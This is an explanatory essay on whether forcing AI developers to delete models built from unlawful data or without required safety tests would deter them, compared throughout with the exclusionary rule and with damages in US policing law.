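# Does forcing developers to discard wrongly obtained capabilities deter unsafe AI development?

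## Two remedies that take away what was wrongly gained

Under the exclusionary rule, courts in the United States generally do not let prosecutors prove guilt with evidence that the police obtained illegally. The rule's main stated purpose is deterrence, since officers have less reason to carry out an illegal search if they cannot use what they find. Since 2019, American regulators have applied a similar idea to technology companies. When a company has built an artificial intelligence (AI) model from data it had no right to use, regulators have sometimes required it to destroy the model along with the data. This remedy is called model deletion, algorithmic disgorgement, or algorithmic destruction.

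A developer may also have to complete a safety process, such as a test for dangerous capabilities or a review by outsiders, before it trains, uses or releases a model. These steps take time, so a developer racing rivals has a reason to skip them. People disagree about whether the threat of losing the model would remove that reason, and much of the disagreement is about how far the experience of the police applies to AI laboratories.

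### One search, and what the police lose

Suppose two officers enter a man's house without a warrant, the written permission of a judge, and find a stolen necklace in a drawer. Before the trial his lawyer asks the judge to suppress the necklace. If the judge finds that the search violated the Fourth Amendment, the part of the Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, the jury never hears about it. The rule reaches past the drawer, too. If a key lying next to the necklace led the officers to a storage unit full of stolen silver, the silver is also out, as "fruit of the poisonous tree". (Courts recognise exceptions, for instance where the police also found the silver by a separate lawful route.)

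The officers face no other penalty under this rule, such as a fine. The man does not get the necklace, and a jury can still convict him on other evidence.

In May 2026 a New York judge suppressed some of the evidence police had found in Luigi Mangione's backpack but admitted other evidence from it. New York prosecutors accuse Mangione of murdering Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Police in Altoona, Pennsylvania, had detained him in a McDonald's in December 2024 and searched the bag there without a warrant. *Luigi Mangione state trial* (Katersky, Charalambous and Simpson, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Carro found that the bag was not within Mangione's reach and that the search was improper. He suppressed what the officers took from it in the restaurant: a gun magazine, a phone, a passport, a wallet and a computer chip. But he admitted the alleged murder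 weapon and a notebook, which officers found in the bag at the police station, because police may list a detained person's belongings without a warrant. The prosecution lost some evidence but kept the part it most wanted, and legal experts told CNN that its case still appeared strong.

The ruling may never matter to a jury. Mangione pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges in August (AP, *A timeline of Luigi Mangione's criminal cases*, 2026). In October, state prosecutors were still arguing that the ban on trying a person twice for the same offence did not block their murder case (Scannell, del Valle and Brown, *State prosecutors argue Luigi Mangione's 'different crimes' mean double jeopardy doesn't apply*, 2026).

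### From judicial integrity to deterrence

American courts once admitted evidence no matter how the police had obtained it. The Supreme Court still held that view in 1904, as Justia's *Development of the Exclusionary Rule* recounts, but abandoned it ten years later in *Weeks v. United States*. Officers had searched Weeks's home twice without a warrant, and a court had convicted him on what they found, including private papers. The justices held unanimously that the trial court should have excluded what the federal officers took. Justice Day's reasoning concerned judges more than police. He wrote that convictions by such methods "should find no sanction in the judgments of the courts". A court that convicts on illegally seized papers becomes a party to the seizure. Judges later called this concern judicial integrity, and it applies whether or not officers behave better afterwards.

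*Weeks* applied only to federal officers. State police could still search illegally and hand the results to federal prosecutors, an arrangement lawyers called the silver platter doctrine. The Court ended it, by five votes to four, in *Elkins v. United States* (1960). In that case, state officers in Oregon had searched a home for obscene films and taken wiretapping equipment. Two Oregon courts held the search unlawful. Federal agents then used their own warrant to collect the same equipment from a bank's safe-deposit box, and federal prosecutors used it to convict the defendants.

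In *Elkins*, Justice Stewart wrote, "The rule is calculated to prevent, not to repair," a sentence later courts kept returning to. He said the rule prevents violations "by removing the incentive to disregard" the constitutional guarantee. He was answering two well-known objections. Benjamin Cardozo, then a New York judge, had written that under such a rule "the criminal is to go free because the constable has blundered". The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore made the same point with two invented Romans, Titus, who runs an illegal lottery, and Flavius, who violates the constitution to catch him. In Wigmore's example, the law lets Titus off in order to teach Flavius to respect the constitution. Stewart replied that both critics were looking back at what people deserved in a case already over, while the rule is meant to influence future searches.

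Stewart acknowledged that no statistics showed that people in states with the rule suffered fewer lawless searches, and he doubted that anyone could assemble conclusive ones. He relied instead on experience. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had worked under the rule for almost half a century without becoming ineffective, and California's attorney general had praised the results after his state adopted it in 1955. Stewart also kept judicial integrity as a reason for the rule, calling it "another consideration" near the end of the opinion.

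A year later, in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Court required every state court to exclude illegally seized evidence. By the count in *Elkins*, 24 states had still been admitting it. Police in Cleveland, looking for a person in hiding, had gone to the home of Dollree Mapp, who refused to let them in without a warrant. According to the lawyer Mangino (2026), in *Mangione Ruling Spurs Re-Examination of Exclusionary Rule*, they came back with a fake one. They found obscene books and pictures, which Ohio convicted her of possessing. Under *Wolf v. Colorado* (1949), the states had to respect the right against unreasonable searches but could choose how to protect it. The Court overruled *Wolf* on that second point. According to Cleveland State University's *Mapp v. Ohio*, the justices had first agreed in conference to strike down Ohio's obscenity law instead, and three of them revived the search question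 in an elevator just afterwards.

*Mapp* relied on both integrity and deterrence, but the two reasons supported different answers in *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), where the Court declined to apply the new rule to searches that state police had made before *Mapp*. If admitting tainted evidence compromises a court's integrity, the date of the search should not matter. If the aim is to change what officers do, the date matters because nobody can deter a search that has already happened. According to Justia's *The Foundations of the Exclusionary Rule*, the *Linkletter* opinion attributed the whole line of cases since *Wolf* to the need for an effective deterrent. By 1974, in *United States v. Calandra*, the Court was calling exclusion a "judicially created remedy" that protects people through its effect on future police conduct, and no longer treated it as a personal right of the person searched.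 A witness before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges, therefore could not invoke it.

This change of reason made the rule harder to defend, because a rule meant to deter is worth keeping only where it deters enough to justify the evidence it excludes. The Supreme Court has argued over that balance in its decisions this century, and Smith (2022), in *When Does the Exclusionary Rule Apply?*, finds that those decisions have narrowed the rule without abolishing it.

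Specific deterrence acts on the person who was penalized. An officer who has lost a gun magazine as evidence, for example, may wait for a warrant next time. General deterrence acts on everyone else who hears of the penalty, probably in large part through training. California's attorney general saw the benefit there, because the new rule meant that all the state's officers needed more education. Both kinds are limited, as Justice Jackson had pointed out in a dissent that *Elkins* quotes. Courts see only the illegal searches that turn up something incriminating, so an officer who breaks into an innocent person's home and finds nothing has no evidence to lose.

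### What a deletion order destroys

In an AI case, the equivalent of the necklace is a very large set of numbers. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes how training produces them. Many successful recent AI models consist of layers of simulated neurons, and each connection between neurons has a number, called a weight, that governs how strongly one neuron influences the next. During training, the developer's computers pass data through this network and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. A network trained this way on images of handwritten digits can then identify a digit in an image it was not trained on.

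Developers pay for a training run, the expensive part of building a model, to get the finished weights. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can largely reproduce the model's capabilities without a training run of their own. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that training cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of 2023.

Erasing every file a developer used for training also leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model will work as before, so an order to delete data may leave the wrongdoer with most of what it gained. Parts of the data can also remain in the weights, as a model can sometimes reproduce passages of its training data word for word.

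The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the photo-storage firm Everalbum misled users about what it would do with their photographs and used them to train a face-recognition model. In such a case, a fine takes some of the company's money. Data deletion removes the photographs, but the software can still recognise faces. Model deletion also removes the weights, so the company has to give up the product or pay to train a lawful replacement.

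Capability rollback is a narrower order. The company removes one ability from the model, here face recognition, or returns to a version from before the breach, and keeps the rest. There is no simple answer to whether engineers can remove one ability cleanly. Withdrawal from the market ends customers' access but leaves the weights intact on the company's machines. The company can still use the model internally or train a new model on its outputs, a technique called distillation that passes on much of the original's ability.

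The officials who introduced model deletion justified it with much the same two reasons that courts had given for exclusion. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote with two co-authors that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from it or from any algorithm built on it, a reason close to judicial integrity. She also wanted the orders to show other companies that illicit collection was "Not worth it", which is an argument from general deterrence. Her colleague Rohit Chopra had dissented in 2019 when the agency fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube, partly because the fine left Google with an algorithm that the data had improved. He later welcomed the Everalbum order for making the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

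### Unlawful data and skipped safety steps

Wilf-Townsend notes that model deletion first came up in disputes over how a company had obtained or used its training data. Skipping a safety process is another kind of wrong, and the difference affects what a deletion order can be said to take back.

Training on unlawful data changes a model's weights, if only slightly, but a test for dangerous capabilities adds nothing to them, so tested and untested copies of a model can be identical. A developer that skips the test saves money and avoids the risk of an unwelcome result, but its main gain is time, which gives it a head start over rivals that ran the test. The model itself is a product of the breach only if the skipped step was required before training, such as a review the developer had to pass to begin the run.

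A skipped safety step therefore resembles a missing warrant more than stolen data. The papers in Weeks's house would have been the same if a judge had approved the search. A warrant is an outsider's check before the act, and courts throw out even sound evidence obtained without one so that officers will submit to the check. A law that required developers to delete models over skipped tests would have a similar purpose, which is to make developers submit to the tests. It would apply a remedy that regulators developed for wrongly obtained data to a wrong that resembles the police officer's.

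In the table, a tainted model is one whose making involved either kind of breach.

| | Exclusionary rule | Model deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoer | Police officers | An AI developer |
| Wrong | An unreasonable search or seizure | Training on unlawful data, or skipping a required safety process |
| Gain | Evidence for use at trial | The tainted model and its revenue; for a skipped step, mainly a head start |
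| Who detects it | The defendant, who asks the judge to suppress | A regulator, a private litigant or an insider |
| Who orders the loss | The trial judge | An agency or a court |
| Who bears it | The prosecution and the public; the officer only indirectly | The developer, and customers who rely on the model |

Wigmore's complaint loses most of its force when the remedy is deleting a model, because no guilty third party like Titus goes free. The developer that broke the rule loses the model, although its customers may lose something as well. Deletion can also be harsher than exclusion. Officers who can't use a necklace as evidence are roughly where they would have been had they never entered the house, whereas a developer that loses a model also loses what it spent on the training run. But violations seem harder to detect in AI. A defendant facing prison has every reason to challenge a search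 and usually knows that it took place, while a developer that skips a test may leave no victim who knows to complain.

Supporters of deletion argue that it takes away what a developer broke the rules to get, which a fine may not do. Others think that fines, personal liability or closer inspection would deter more, because developers can easily discount a penalty that is rare and late. Wilf-Townsend is more cautious: he accepts that deletion has advantages but objects that the FTC's wording would destroy a model over any fraction of unlawful data, and he wants courts to weigh culpability and hardship first. Some would defend the remedy even if it deterred nobody, on the old principle that a wrongdoer should not keep the proceeds. They also disagree about several facts: whether the exclusionary rule ever changed how police behave, how likely and how large a developer's loss would be, what deletion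 orders have achieved so far, whether anyone can take back a capability once it exists, and how often a developer could keep its model by arguing that it would have reached the same result lawfully.

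## The case that losing the gain deters

Yale Kamisar, a law professor and a leading defender of the exclusionary rule, pointed to how the police reacted when *Mapp* imposed the rule on them in 1961. As Bandes (2009) recounts in *The Roberts Court and the Future of the Exclusionary Rule*, New York City's police commissioner said the decision had created "tidal waves and earthquakes" in law enforcement, and that he had to retrain his whole department, from the top administrators to thousands of foot patrolmen and detectives. But New York's officers had already been under the same limits for twelve years, because the Fourth Amendment had bound state and local police since *Wolf* in 1949. Kamisar asked why they all needed retraining, what their earlier training in search and seizure had been like, and whether they had received any.

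The argument is strong because *Mapp* changed what a police department lost by making an illegal search without changing which searches were illegal, and the department then began to teach the rules. The states had also had the twelve years before *Mapp* to try other remedies, and by 1961 the Supreme Court thought experience had shown them to be ineffective. Bandes adds that before 1961 it was nearly impossible to bring a civil rights suit against an individual officer.

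She goes further and writes that critics have never called the rule ineffective, only too harmful. That overstates the agreement, since researchers have long disputed whether the rule changes what officers do. Departments responded to *Mapp* by retraining officers, but an officer can take a class on warrants and carry on as before. Her answer to the objection about harm is better. Courts exclude evidence that the police would never have had if they had obeyed the Fourth Amendment, so the loss comes from the Amendment, not the remedy. The same applies to a deleted model, but only to the extent that the developer needed the breach to build it.

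### When a fine becomes a price

Supporters of model deletion also point to the weakness of the alternatives. In 2019 Google settled a case over children's data on YouTube for $170 million. Fortune's *A $170 Million Joke* (2019) compared the fine with Google's profit of $30.7 billion the year before. The fine equaled about two days' profit, and the article called the violation "a sound business decision, though an amoral one". A company that expects a penalty of this size can budget for it like any other cost.

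But a fine that is small for Google could still exceed what Google gained from the breach, and deterrence depends on that comparison. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, projected revenue from targeted advertising over the whole period of the violation and concluded that Google would profit even after paying the fine. His estimate left out what Google had saved by not complying, what the data was worth to its other services, and the added value of the prediction algorithm it had trained on the data. He wanted a penalty set at a multiple of the gain. In a 2012 case against Google, the FTC had obtained $22.5 million for a violation that it thought had earned the company at most about $4 million.

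Two of the commissioners who voted for the settlement, Simons and Wilson, replied that a penalty should exceed the gain and that this one did. The public version of Chopra's dissent blacks out his figures, so outsiders can't check who was right. The dispute shows how hard it is to estimate a company's gain. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a large enough fine could deter as well as deletion does, but a regulator would first have to work out how large. An order to delete the model avoids most of that calculation.

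Sometimes the regulator cannot fine the company. The photo-storage firm Everalbum paid no penalty, which Chopra (2021) regretted in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*. He explained that the FTC had not written the rule it would need to seek penalties for a first offence of this kind. Without the deletion order, Everalbum would have lost little more than the photographs. Private plaintiffs have a similar difficulty, according to Wilf-Townsend, because courts hesitate to put a dollar value on lost privacy and may award no damages. A plaintiff who asks for deletion can point to what the company holds without having to price the harm.

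Chopra also noted that Everalbum had been more careful with users in Illinois, Washington and Texas, which had their own laws on face recognition and biometric data. This is some evidence that companies adjust to legal risk, even state by state. It is weaker evidence that the threat of deletion in particular deters them, because the Illinois law is best known for letting individuals sue for money. The example therefore also supports the case for relying on damages.

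### Why the loss has to reach the model

When a company deletes only its data, its model still contains what the law professor Tiffany Li calls an "algorithmic shadow" of that data. Wilf-Townsend, who quotes her, adds that the company can use this model to help train the next one, which makes losing the data less of a setback.

A company that keeps a model trained on illegal data also keeps its lead over competitors, and that lead can grow. Chopra argued that YouTube's recommendation system had learned from the illegal data what children like to watch, and that competitors who obeyed the law could not learn this. Makers of children's videos then depended on YouTube even more. Slaughter argues more generally in *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021) that companies with more data can train better algorithms, and may eventually get so far ahead that new entrants never catch up.

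So the order has to cover the model. In Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, Slaughter asks how the agency can address a company's incentives, "not just the surface-level practice". In CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*, Meredith Whittaker, a former adviser to the FTC, says large technology companies spend $5 million on staff T-shirts that don't fit, but "the data and the models are where the money is".

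Li would make deletion a right that individuals could invoke under privacy law. She accepts that this could make compliance more burdensome, and expects the higher risk to make companies more careful with data. In *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2024), Hutson and Winters argue that businesses that cause algorithmic harm should risk losing significant parts of their AI work, including datasets and models. They predict, in a passage Wilf-Townsend quotes, that the remedy would discourage "wanton data extractionism" and deter harmful AI more broadly. The FTC had used the remedy in five cases by mid-2023, according to CyberScoop, so there was little experience for testing such predictions.

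### The moral-hazard argument

Moral hazard is an insurance term for people's tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the losses. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to developers who train on data they had no right to use.

Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that a developer that downloads a pirated library breaks the law as soon as it saves the files, and that nothing it does later can change that, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still stolen them. They argue that the developer is liable even if it repairs the model so that its outputs are statistically identical to those of a model that never saw the data. Many engineers, by contrast, assume that a model is acceptable if it no longer produces the offending material.

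A developer that obtains data unlawfully avoids the cost of obtaining it lawfully, which can be large because a model's quality depends heavily on a small share of very good material, such as professional journalism and books. The developer also saves time, since good data speeds up training and brings the product to market sooner. It keeps both the money and the time it saved even if it later deletes the files.

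If a company expects to lose less by being caught than it would have paid for licences, copying without permission is the rational choice. A rule that only makes wrongdoers hand back what they took, and only when caught, gives them a reason to keep trying. A rule that makes a developer delete the files but lets it keep the model is even weaker, because the developer has already turned the files into a permanent commercial asset. The data's influence is also hard to remove, since training spreads it across the whole network and the developer may have saved earlier versions of the model. Utsunomiya and colleagues conclude that the remedy has to extend to the model itself.

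Suppose that licences for a collection of books and articles would cost $40 million and the training run costs $80 million. A developer copies the collection without paying. If the only sanction is to delete the files, the developer ends up $40 million better off than an honest rival, even when regulators catch it. A $10 million fine reduces the advantage to $30 million. If the developer must delete the model, it has wasted $80 million on training and still has to buy the licences, or find other data, before it can build a lawful replacement. Requiring developers to delete the model can therefore deter copying when requiring them to delete only the files would not. The deterrent is weaker if regulators seldom discover the copying, or if the model has earned back its cost before the order arrives.

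The paper assumes that training on copyrighted works without permission is infringement. Many developers say it is fair use, and Utsunomiya and colleagues concede that the law is unsettled. The moral-hazard argument does not depend on this assumption, because it applies to any rule about data that is expensive to obey, including a contract or a privacy law. Utsunomiya and colleagues also propose collective licensing bodies that charge developers one standard fee, which would make it cheaper to obey and so reduce what a developer gains by cheating.

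### Keeping records

Ben Winters, who co-wrote the *Stop Model* article, told CyberScoop that one of the remedy's biggest opportunities is that it would force companies to keep records. FTC orders have generally covered any model built even partly from the unlawful data. If a company had ten models and had used such data in only one, a log of what went into each would let it show that the other nine were clean. Without a log it couldn't, and Winters expects that the agency would not be "particularly charitable" and would order it to delete too much. IAPP's *Explaining model disgorgement* similarly warns privacy professionals that a company without a documented trail for its training data has "tripped at the starting line".

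Good records could also make the loss smaller. Utsunomiya and colleagues suggest that developers save copies of a model at frequent intervals during training and record when each source of data is added. If a source later turns out to be unlawful, the developer can return to the last copy saved before that source was added and retrain from there. Developers have to plan for this in advance. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, told CyberScoop that AI systems "are not designed to be rolled back to certain points in time". Supporters hope the threat of deletion will lead developers to design them that way.

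Policing offers a close parallel. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama investigator arrested Bennie Dean Herring on a warrant from a neighbouring county, then searched him and found contraband and a weapon. The neighbouring county's database still listed the warrant as open because nobody had entered its recall five months earlier. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence, reasoning that exclusion does little to deter isolated carelessness. Justice Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that negligence law assumes liability makes people take more care. Bandes sides with her and argues that penalising such errors would give police agencies a reason to keep accurate records. The argument about data records depends on the same assumption about liability, because poor records probably result from haste more often than from a plan to cheat.

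However, a log that can show nine models were trained on lawfully obtained data can also show that a tenth was not, so a developer that knows it is using pirated books may prefer to keep no log. Keeping one is in its interest only if regulators treat a missing log at least as harshly as an incriminating one.

### From unlawful data to skipped safety steps

Most of these writers were concerned only with data. Slaughter and Chopra wrote about companies that had collected it illegally, and Utsunomiya and colleagues discuss copyright, contracts and unfair competition. Hutson and Winters discuss harmful AI in general, but they would delete only work "affected by the illegally acquired data". The FTC went further in 2024 with a deletion order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition that wrongly flagged customers as criminals. Among other charges, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid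 had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, which comes close to skipping a safety step. The argument still needs further assumptions to show that the threat of deletion would stop developers from skipping required tests.

One problem is that regulators would delete a model that turned out to be safe. Suppose a developer releases a model without a required test for dangerous capabilities, gets caught, runs the test and passes. If passing late lets developers keep their models, a developer that feels confident of passing has no reason to test before release. Supporters would have to say, as Utsunomiya and colleagues say of copying, that the breach was complete on release and cannot be cured later. Courts reason this way when they exclude sound evidence because the police had no warrant. But destroying a valuable model that has just passed its test would look wasteful, and developers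 might bet that no regulator would do it. Officials have become reluctant to order deletion even for unlawful data. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that FTC commissioner Mark Meador described such deletions as "viewed as the more extreme measures".

The argument also depends on deletion taking away time, the main thing a developer gains by skipping a test. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite a 1990 trade-secrets case in which an American appeals court accepted an injunction as a way to cancel a wrongdoer's head start. Deletion would do the same if rebuilding the model took longer than the test would have. That seems likely when the test takes weeks and training takes months, but it is less certain when the developer still has its code, prepared data and everything its engineers learned the first time.

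Finally, deterrence requires that someone detect the violation. Unlawfully used data can sometimes be detected from a model's output. Wilf-Townsend cites Google researchers who got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. But a skipped safety test leaves no such trace in the model. For the threat to deter developers from skipping tests, the law would have to require them to log their safety tests as well as their data, and treat any unlogged test as not having been run.

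## The case that other penalties would deter more

Most serious critics of the exclusionary rule also want the police to obey the Fourth Amendment, but they think that throwing out evidence is a poor way to achieve this and that making somebody pay damages would work better. Dallin Oaks, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued for this in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure* (Oaks 1970). He gathered the available figures on police searches and thought they neither proved nor disproved that the rule deters. In a postscript that he called "an argument, not a conclusion", he wrote that courts should abolish the rule, "but not quite yet". He thought the law first needed an effective way for people to sue the officer who had searched them illegally, or the officer's employer.

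### What exclusion leaves untouched

Excluding evidence penalizes the police only if a case reaches court and the prosecutor needs that evidence, and much police work never gets that far. Oaks cites an account of officers who searched suspected gamblers without legal grounds and kept the money and equipment they found, with no intention of prosecuting anyone. The courts freed the gamblers, but the police had already achieved their aim. The rule does just as little to deter an officer from beating a prisoner or taking a bribe.

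A developer can be in the same position as those officers. If it uses an untested model internally for six months to write code and help design the next model, and then retires the untested model, an order to delete it takes away nothing the developer still wants.

Losing the evidence may not hurt the officer who made the search either. Oaks looked for a police agency that punished officers when judges excluded their evidence, and found none. Five years later, Geller's *Enforcing the Fourth Amendment* listed objections of this kind under headings such as "No Personal Bite", "Delayed Bite" and "Misdirected Bite".

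In *Fourth Amendment First Principles* (1994), the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar objects that the exclusionary rule rewards the wrong people. He imagines that police search the adjoining houses of identical twins on the same inadequate grounds, and find nothing at Adam's and a bloodstained shirt at Bob's. The police have wronged the twins equally, and in a suit for damages each would recover the same amount. Under the exclusionary rule, Adam gets nothing, while Bob may escape a twenty-year sentence for murder. "The more guilty you are, the more you benefit," Amar writes. He would instead charge the police department a sum large enough to deter as much as exclusion does, and spend it on training officers or helping victims of violent crime. He adds that the framers of the Fourth Amendment expected lawsuits to enforce it, since they knew that English juries had awarded John Wilkes a fortune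 against the officials behind an illegal search.

The case of the twins shows that exclusion is unfair, but it shows less about whether exclusion deters. Deterring someone who breaks a rule for gain takes a bigger threat when the gain is bigger. A penalty that rises with the value of the evidence, or of the model, provides that automatically, but it does not rise with the danger. If two developers skip the same test, and one model earns billions while the other has few users, deletion will cost the first developer far more, even if the second model is more dangerous.

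### Taking back the gain or charging for the harm

Standen (2000), in *The Exclusionary Rule and Damages*, treats the exclusion of evidence as restitution, which takes back what the wrongdoer gained, whereas damages are based on what the victim lost. With perfect enforcement of both, exclusion would deter more only if the police gained more from illegal searches than their victims lost. Standen doubts that they do, because many illegal searches hurt someone and produce no evidence, and a single piece of evidence seldom decides a trial. Exclusion could still deter more if it led to more enforcement, but defendants fight hardest over the most incriminating evidence, which need not come from the worst searches. And even where the police gain more than the victim loses, lawmakers could set damages above that gain.

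With AI, which penalty deters more depends on the kind of breach. When a company trains on private photographs, each person's loss is small or hard to price and the model may be very valuable, so the company would lose more by forfeiting its gain than by paying damages. But a developer that skips a safety test may gain only a few weeks, while a model that helped someone build a weapon could do enormous harm. Standen's reasoning favours damages in that case, at least if the developer could pay them.

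Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, proposed in 1981 that liability for illegal searches replace exclusion. Friehe and Miceli (2018), in *On the role of the exclusionary rule for optimal law enforcement effort*, explain the reasoning with a little algebra. Call the harm to the person searched B, the chance of finding critical evidence P, and the value of a conviction to society L. A search is worth making if B is less than P × L. With invented figures of $1,000 for the harm and $100,000 for the conviction, a 2% chance of finding the evidence is enough. Under the exclusionary rule, a court asks instead whether P reached a fixed threshold, and would throw out what this search found. If the police had to pay the $1,000, they would make the searches that were worth it and skip the rest, and no criminal would benefit. (Friehe and Miceli's own model gives exclusion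 a better result. It can make society better off by committing the state to a less intense contest with offenders.)

This approach in effect lets the police conduct an illegal search as long as they pay for it. Applied to AI, it would let a developer skip a required test whenever it felt sure enough that its model was harmless. Regulators require tests largely because they do not want to rely on the developer's confidence.

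### Who pays when someone sues the police

People can sue police officers for violating their constitutional rights, but a doctrine called qualified immunity blocks many of these suits. It protects an officer who did not violate "clearly established law", and the Supreme Court has said that it covers "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law". The Court justified the doctrine partly by arguing that officers who feared paying damages themselves would become too timid to do their jobs.

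Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, investigated whether police officers pay toward settlements and judgments in cases against them. She asked the seventy largest American law enforcement agencies and seventy smaller ones for their settlements and judgments from 2006 to 2011, and which of these officers had contributed to. She obtained the information for forty-four of the large agencies and thirty-seven of the smaller ones, which together employed about a fifth of the country's officers. In the large agencies, plaintiffs won more than $730 million in about 9,225 civil rights cases. Officers contributed in about 0.41% of those cases and paid about 0.02% of the money. In the smaller agencies, no officer paid anything.

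Nearly all the officers who contributed worked in New York City, where the median payment was $2,125. Elsewhere, governments paid even for officers they had fired or prosecuted, and even where a law or policy forbade it. Some refused to cover the officer but paid the whole settlement if the plaintiff dropped the officer from the case.

At least nineteen of the forty-four large agencies relied on their staff's memory to answer, and twenty-six others supplied no usable answer. Schwartz argues that her figures would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion, which seems right. Oaks reports an older and much smaller sample that supports the same conclusion. Plaintiffs won eighteen of thirty-five suits against Chicago police in the 1960s. The city paid, and the department did not reprimand any of the officers.

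Damages could still work if they pushed cities to train and supervise their officers better. But Schwartz found that the money often came from a city's general funds, so the police department lost little or nothing. In Los Angeles County, civil rights payments for the sheriff's department averaged about $8.9 million a year, or 0.3% of the department's budget. Eighteen of the largest cities and counties kept no record of what police lawsuits cost them each year. These findings are a poor test of Amar's proposal, because he would make the department itself pay, but they do show how easily a government can defeat a penalty by paying it from another budget.

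Making the officer pay creates a different problem, because victims may be unable to collect. In October 2025 a Denver jury awarded nearly $20 million to six bystanders wounded when police fired into a crowded nightlife district. According to The Marshall Project's *Who Should Pay Victims of Police Misconduct?* (2025), the city argued that the shooting was negligence and not a direct constitutional violation. A judge agreed, so the state law that requires cities to pay did not apply, and one officer was left liable for the whole sum, at least until further litigation. Most officers are "judgment-proof", meaning that they earn modest salaries and the law protects their homes and retirement savings from creditors. If cities refuse to pay for the worst conduct, its victims will find it hardest to collect. Raising an award also adds no deterrence once it exceeds what the officer owns. Schwartz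 suggests that officers pay a few thousand or tens of thousands of dollars, depending on their blame and their means, and that the government pay the rest.

Christopher Slobogin, a criminal law scholar, has proposed a different way to decide who pays. Vanderbilt Law School's *How to Hold Police and Criminals Accountable* says that under his scheme the state would seek a financial penalty for each violation. The officer would pay if he had acted in bad faith, and otherwise the department would. Slobogin also expects that judges would enforce the Fourth Amendment more fully. By the law school's conservative estimate, excluding evidence lets about 10,000 felons and 55,000 people guilty of lesser crimes escape punishment each year, and judges who worry about this have a reason to decide that a search was legal.

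### What other penalties would add for AI developers

Damages would cover carelessness that breaks no rule. A developer can run every required test badly, or release a model that passes them all and still does harm. An order to delete models over skipped tests would apply in neither case. A developer that must pay for whatever harm its model does has a reason to look for dangers the regulator never listed.

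But a claimant has to suffer harm, trace it to the model and win in court, so a developer that skips a test pays no damages if nobody is hurt. Damages also deter less well when the harm is greater than the developer can pay for. A company worth $5 billion cannot pay more than that, so its owners lose the same amount whether the model does $50 billion of harm or $500 billion. Schwartz cites the economist Steven Shavell, who observed that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause tend to take too many risks and too little care. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers were willing to cover such losses.

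European Union law allows regulators to fine AI developers a share of their turnover. A fine set that way would have cost Google far more than the $170 million it paid over YouTube. It can also penalize a developer that has already retired its untested model. Regulators can match the fine to the seriousness of the breach without cutting off the model's customers, so they would probably impose fines more readily than they would order deletion.

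Turnover is a poor measure of some AI companies' resources, though, because a young laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money on training before it sells much. If the maximum fine were 10% of turnover, a laboratory with sales of $50 million would risk $5 million, which it might gladly pay to release a model a month sooner. It would also keep the model and much of its head start.

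Personal liability punishes the person who decides to skip a safety test. A chief executive may be willing to risk the company's model, since the shareholders bear most of the loss, but not his own savings or freedom. Personal liability still deters him when the company is close to bankruptcy and has little left to lose.

The police evidence suggests that employers would often pay penalties for their executives. A company has a reason to cover someone who skipped a test for its benefit. Lawmakers could prohibit this, but Schwartz found governments that paid despite such prohibitions. Prison sentences and bans on running a company are harder to evade because an employer cannot serve them for an executive. But they require proof of who knew what, which gives executives a reason to avoid finding out whether their staff ran the tests.

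Prior approval, which is a requirement rather than a penalty, would make a developer show a regulator that it has completed the safety process before it trains or releases a model. The regulator would then have less need to discover skipped tests later, because it could check whether the developer has an approval. Customers and data-centre operators could also ask to see the approval. A refusal before training can prevent a dangerous model from being built, whereas a deletion order comes after the model exists and may have been copied.

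A prior approval requirement still needs a penalty to enforce it, just as courts enforce the warrant requirement by excluding evidence. If a developer trains a model secretly, deleting the model is an obvious candidate for that penalty.

Approval can also become a formality. Amar argues that judges extended probable cause, the standard for issuing a warrant, to many other kinds of searches. They then had to dilute it, because airport screening would be impossible if screeners needed good reason to suspect each passenger of carrying a gun. He says the diluted standard now lets judges issue warrants too easily. A regulator that had to approve hundreds of training runs might similarly lower its standards, and a developer whose model did harm could then defend itself by pointing to the approval.

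### An alternative that nobody enforces

Oaks wanted courts to keep excluding illegally obtained evidence until a replacement existed, because constitutional rights would be only "pious pronouncements" if violating them had no consequence. Exclusion also gave judges regular opportunities to say what the police may do. More than half a century later, American courts still exclude evidence, and people still lack the effective right to sue that he wanted.

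In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), the Supreme Court declined to exclude evidence from a home that officers had entered too soon after announcing themselves. The majority relied partly on the possibility of civil suits. *The "New" Exclusionary Rule Debate* (Dripps, 2010) quotes Justice Breyer's dissent, in which he pointed out that reported violations of this kind were "legion", but that the majority had not cited one reported case in which a plaintiff collected more than nominal damages for the violation alone.

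Some who want to replace the exclusionary rule share these doubts about lawsuits. Barnett, in *Replacing the Exclusionary Rule With Something Better*, doesn't expect suits against individual officers to do enough, because they depend on whether the officer or the accuser is believed, and the public sympathises with the officer. He would send claims to an administrative court instead. Rosenthal, who defends the rule while conceding its faults, argues that it deters to some extent because losing evidence is politically damaging.

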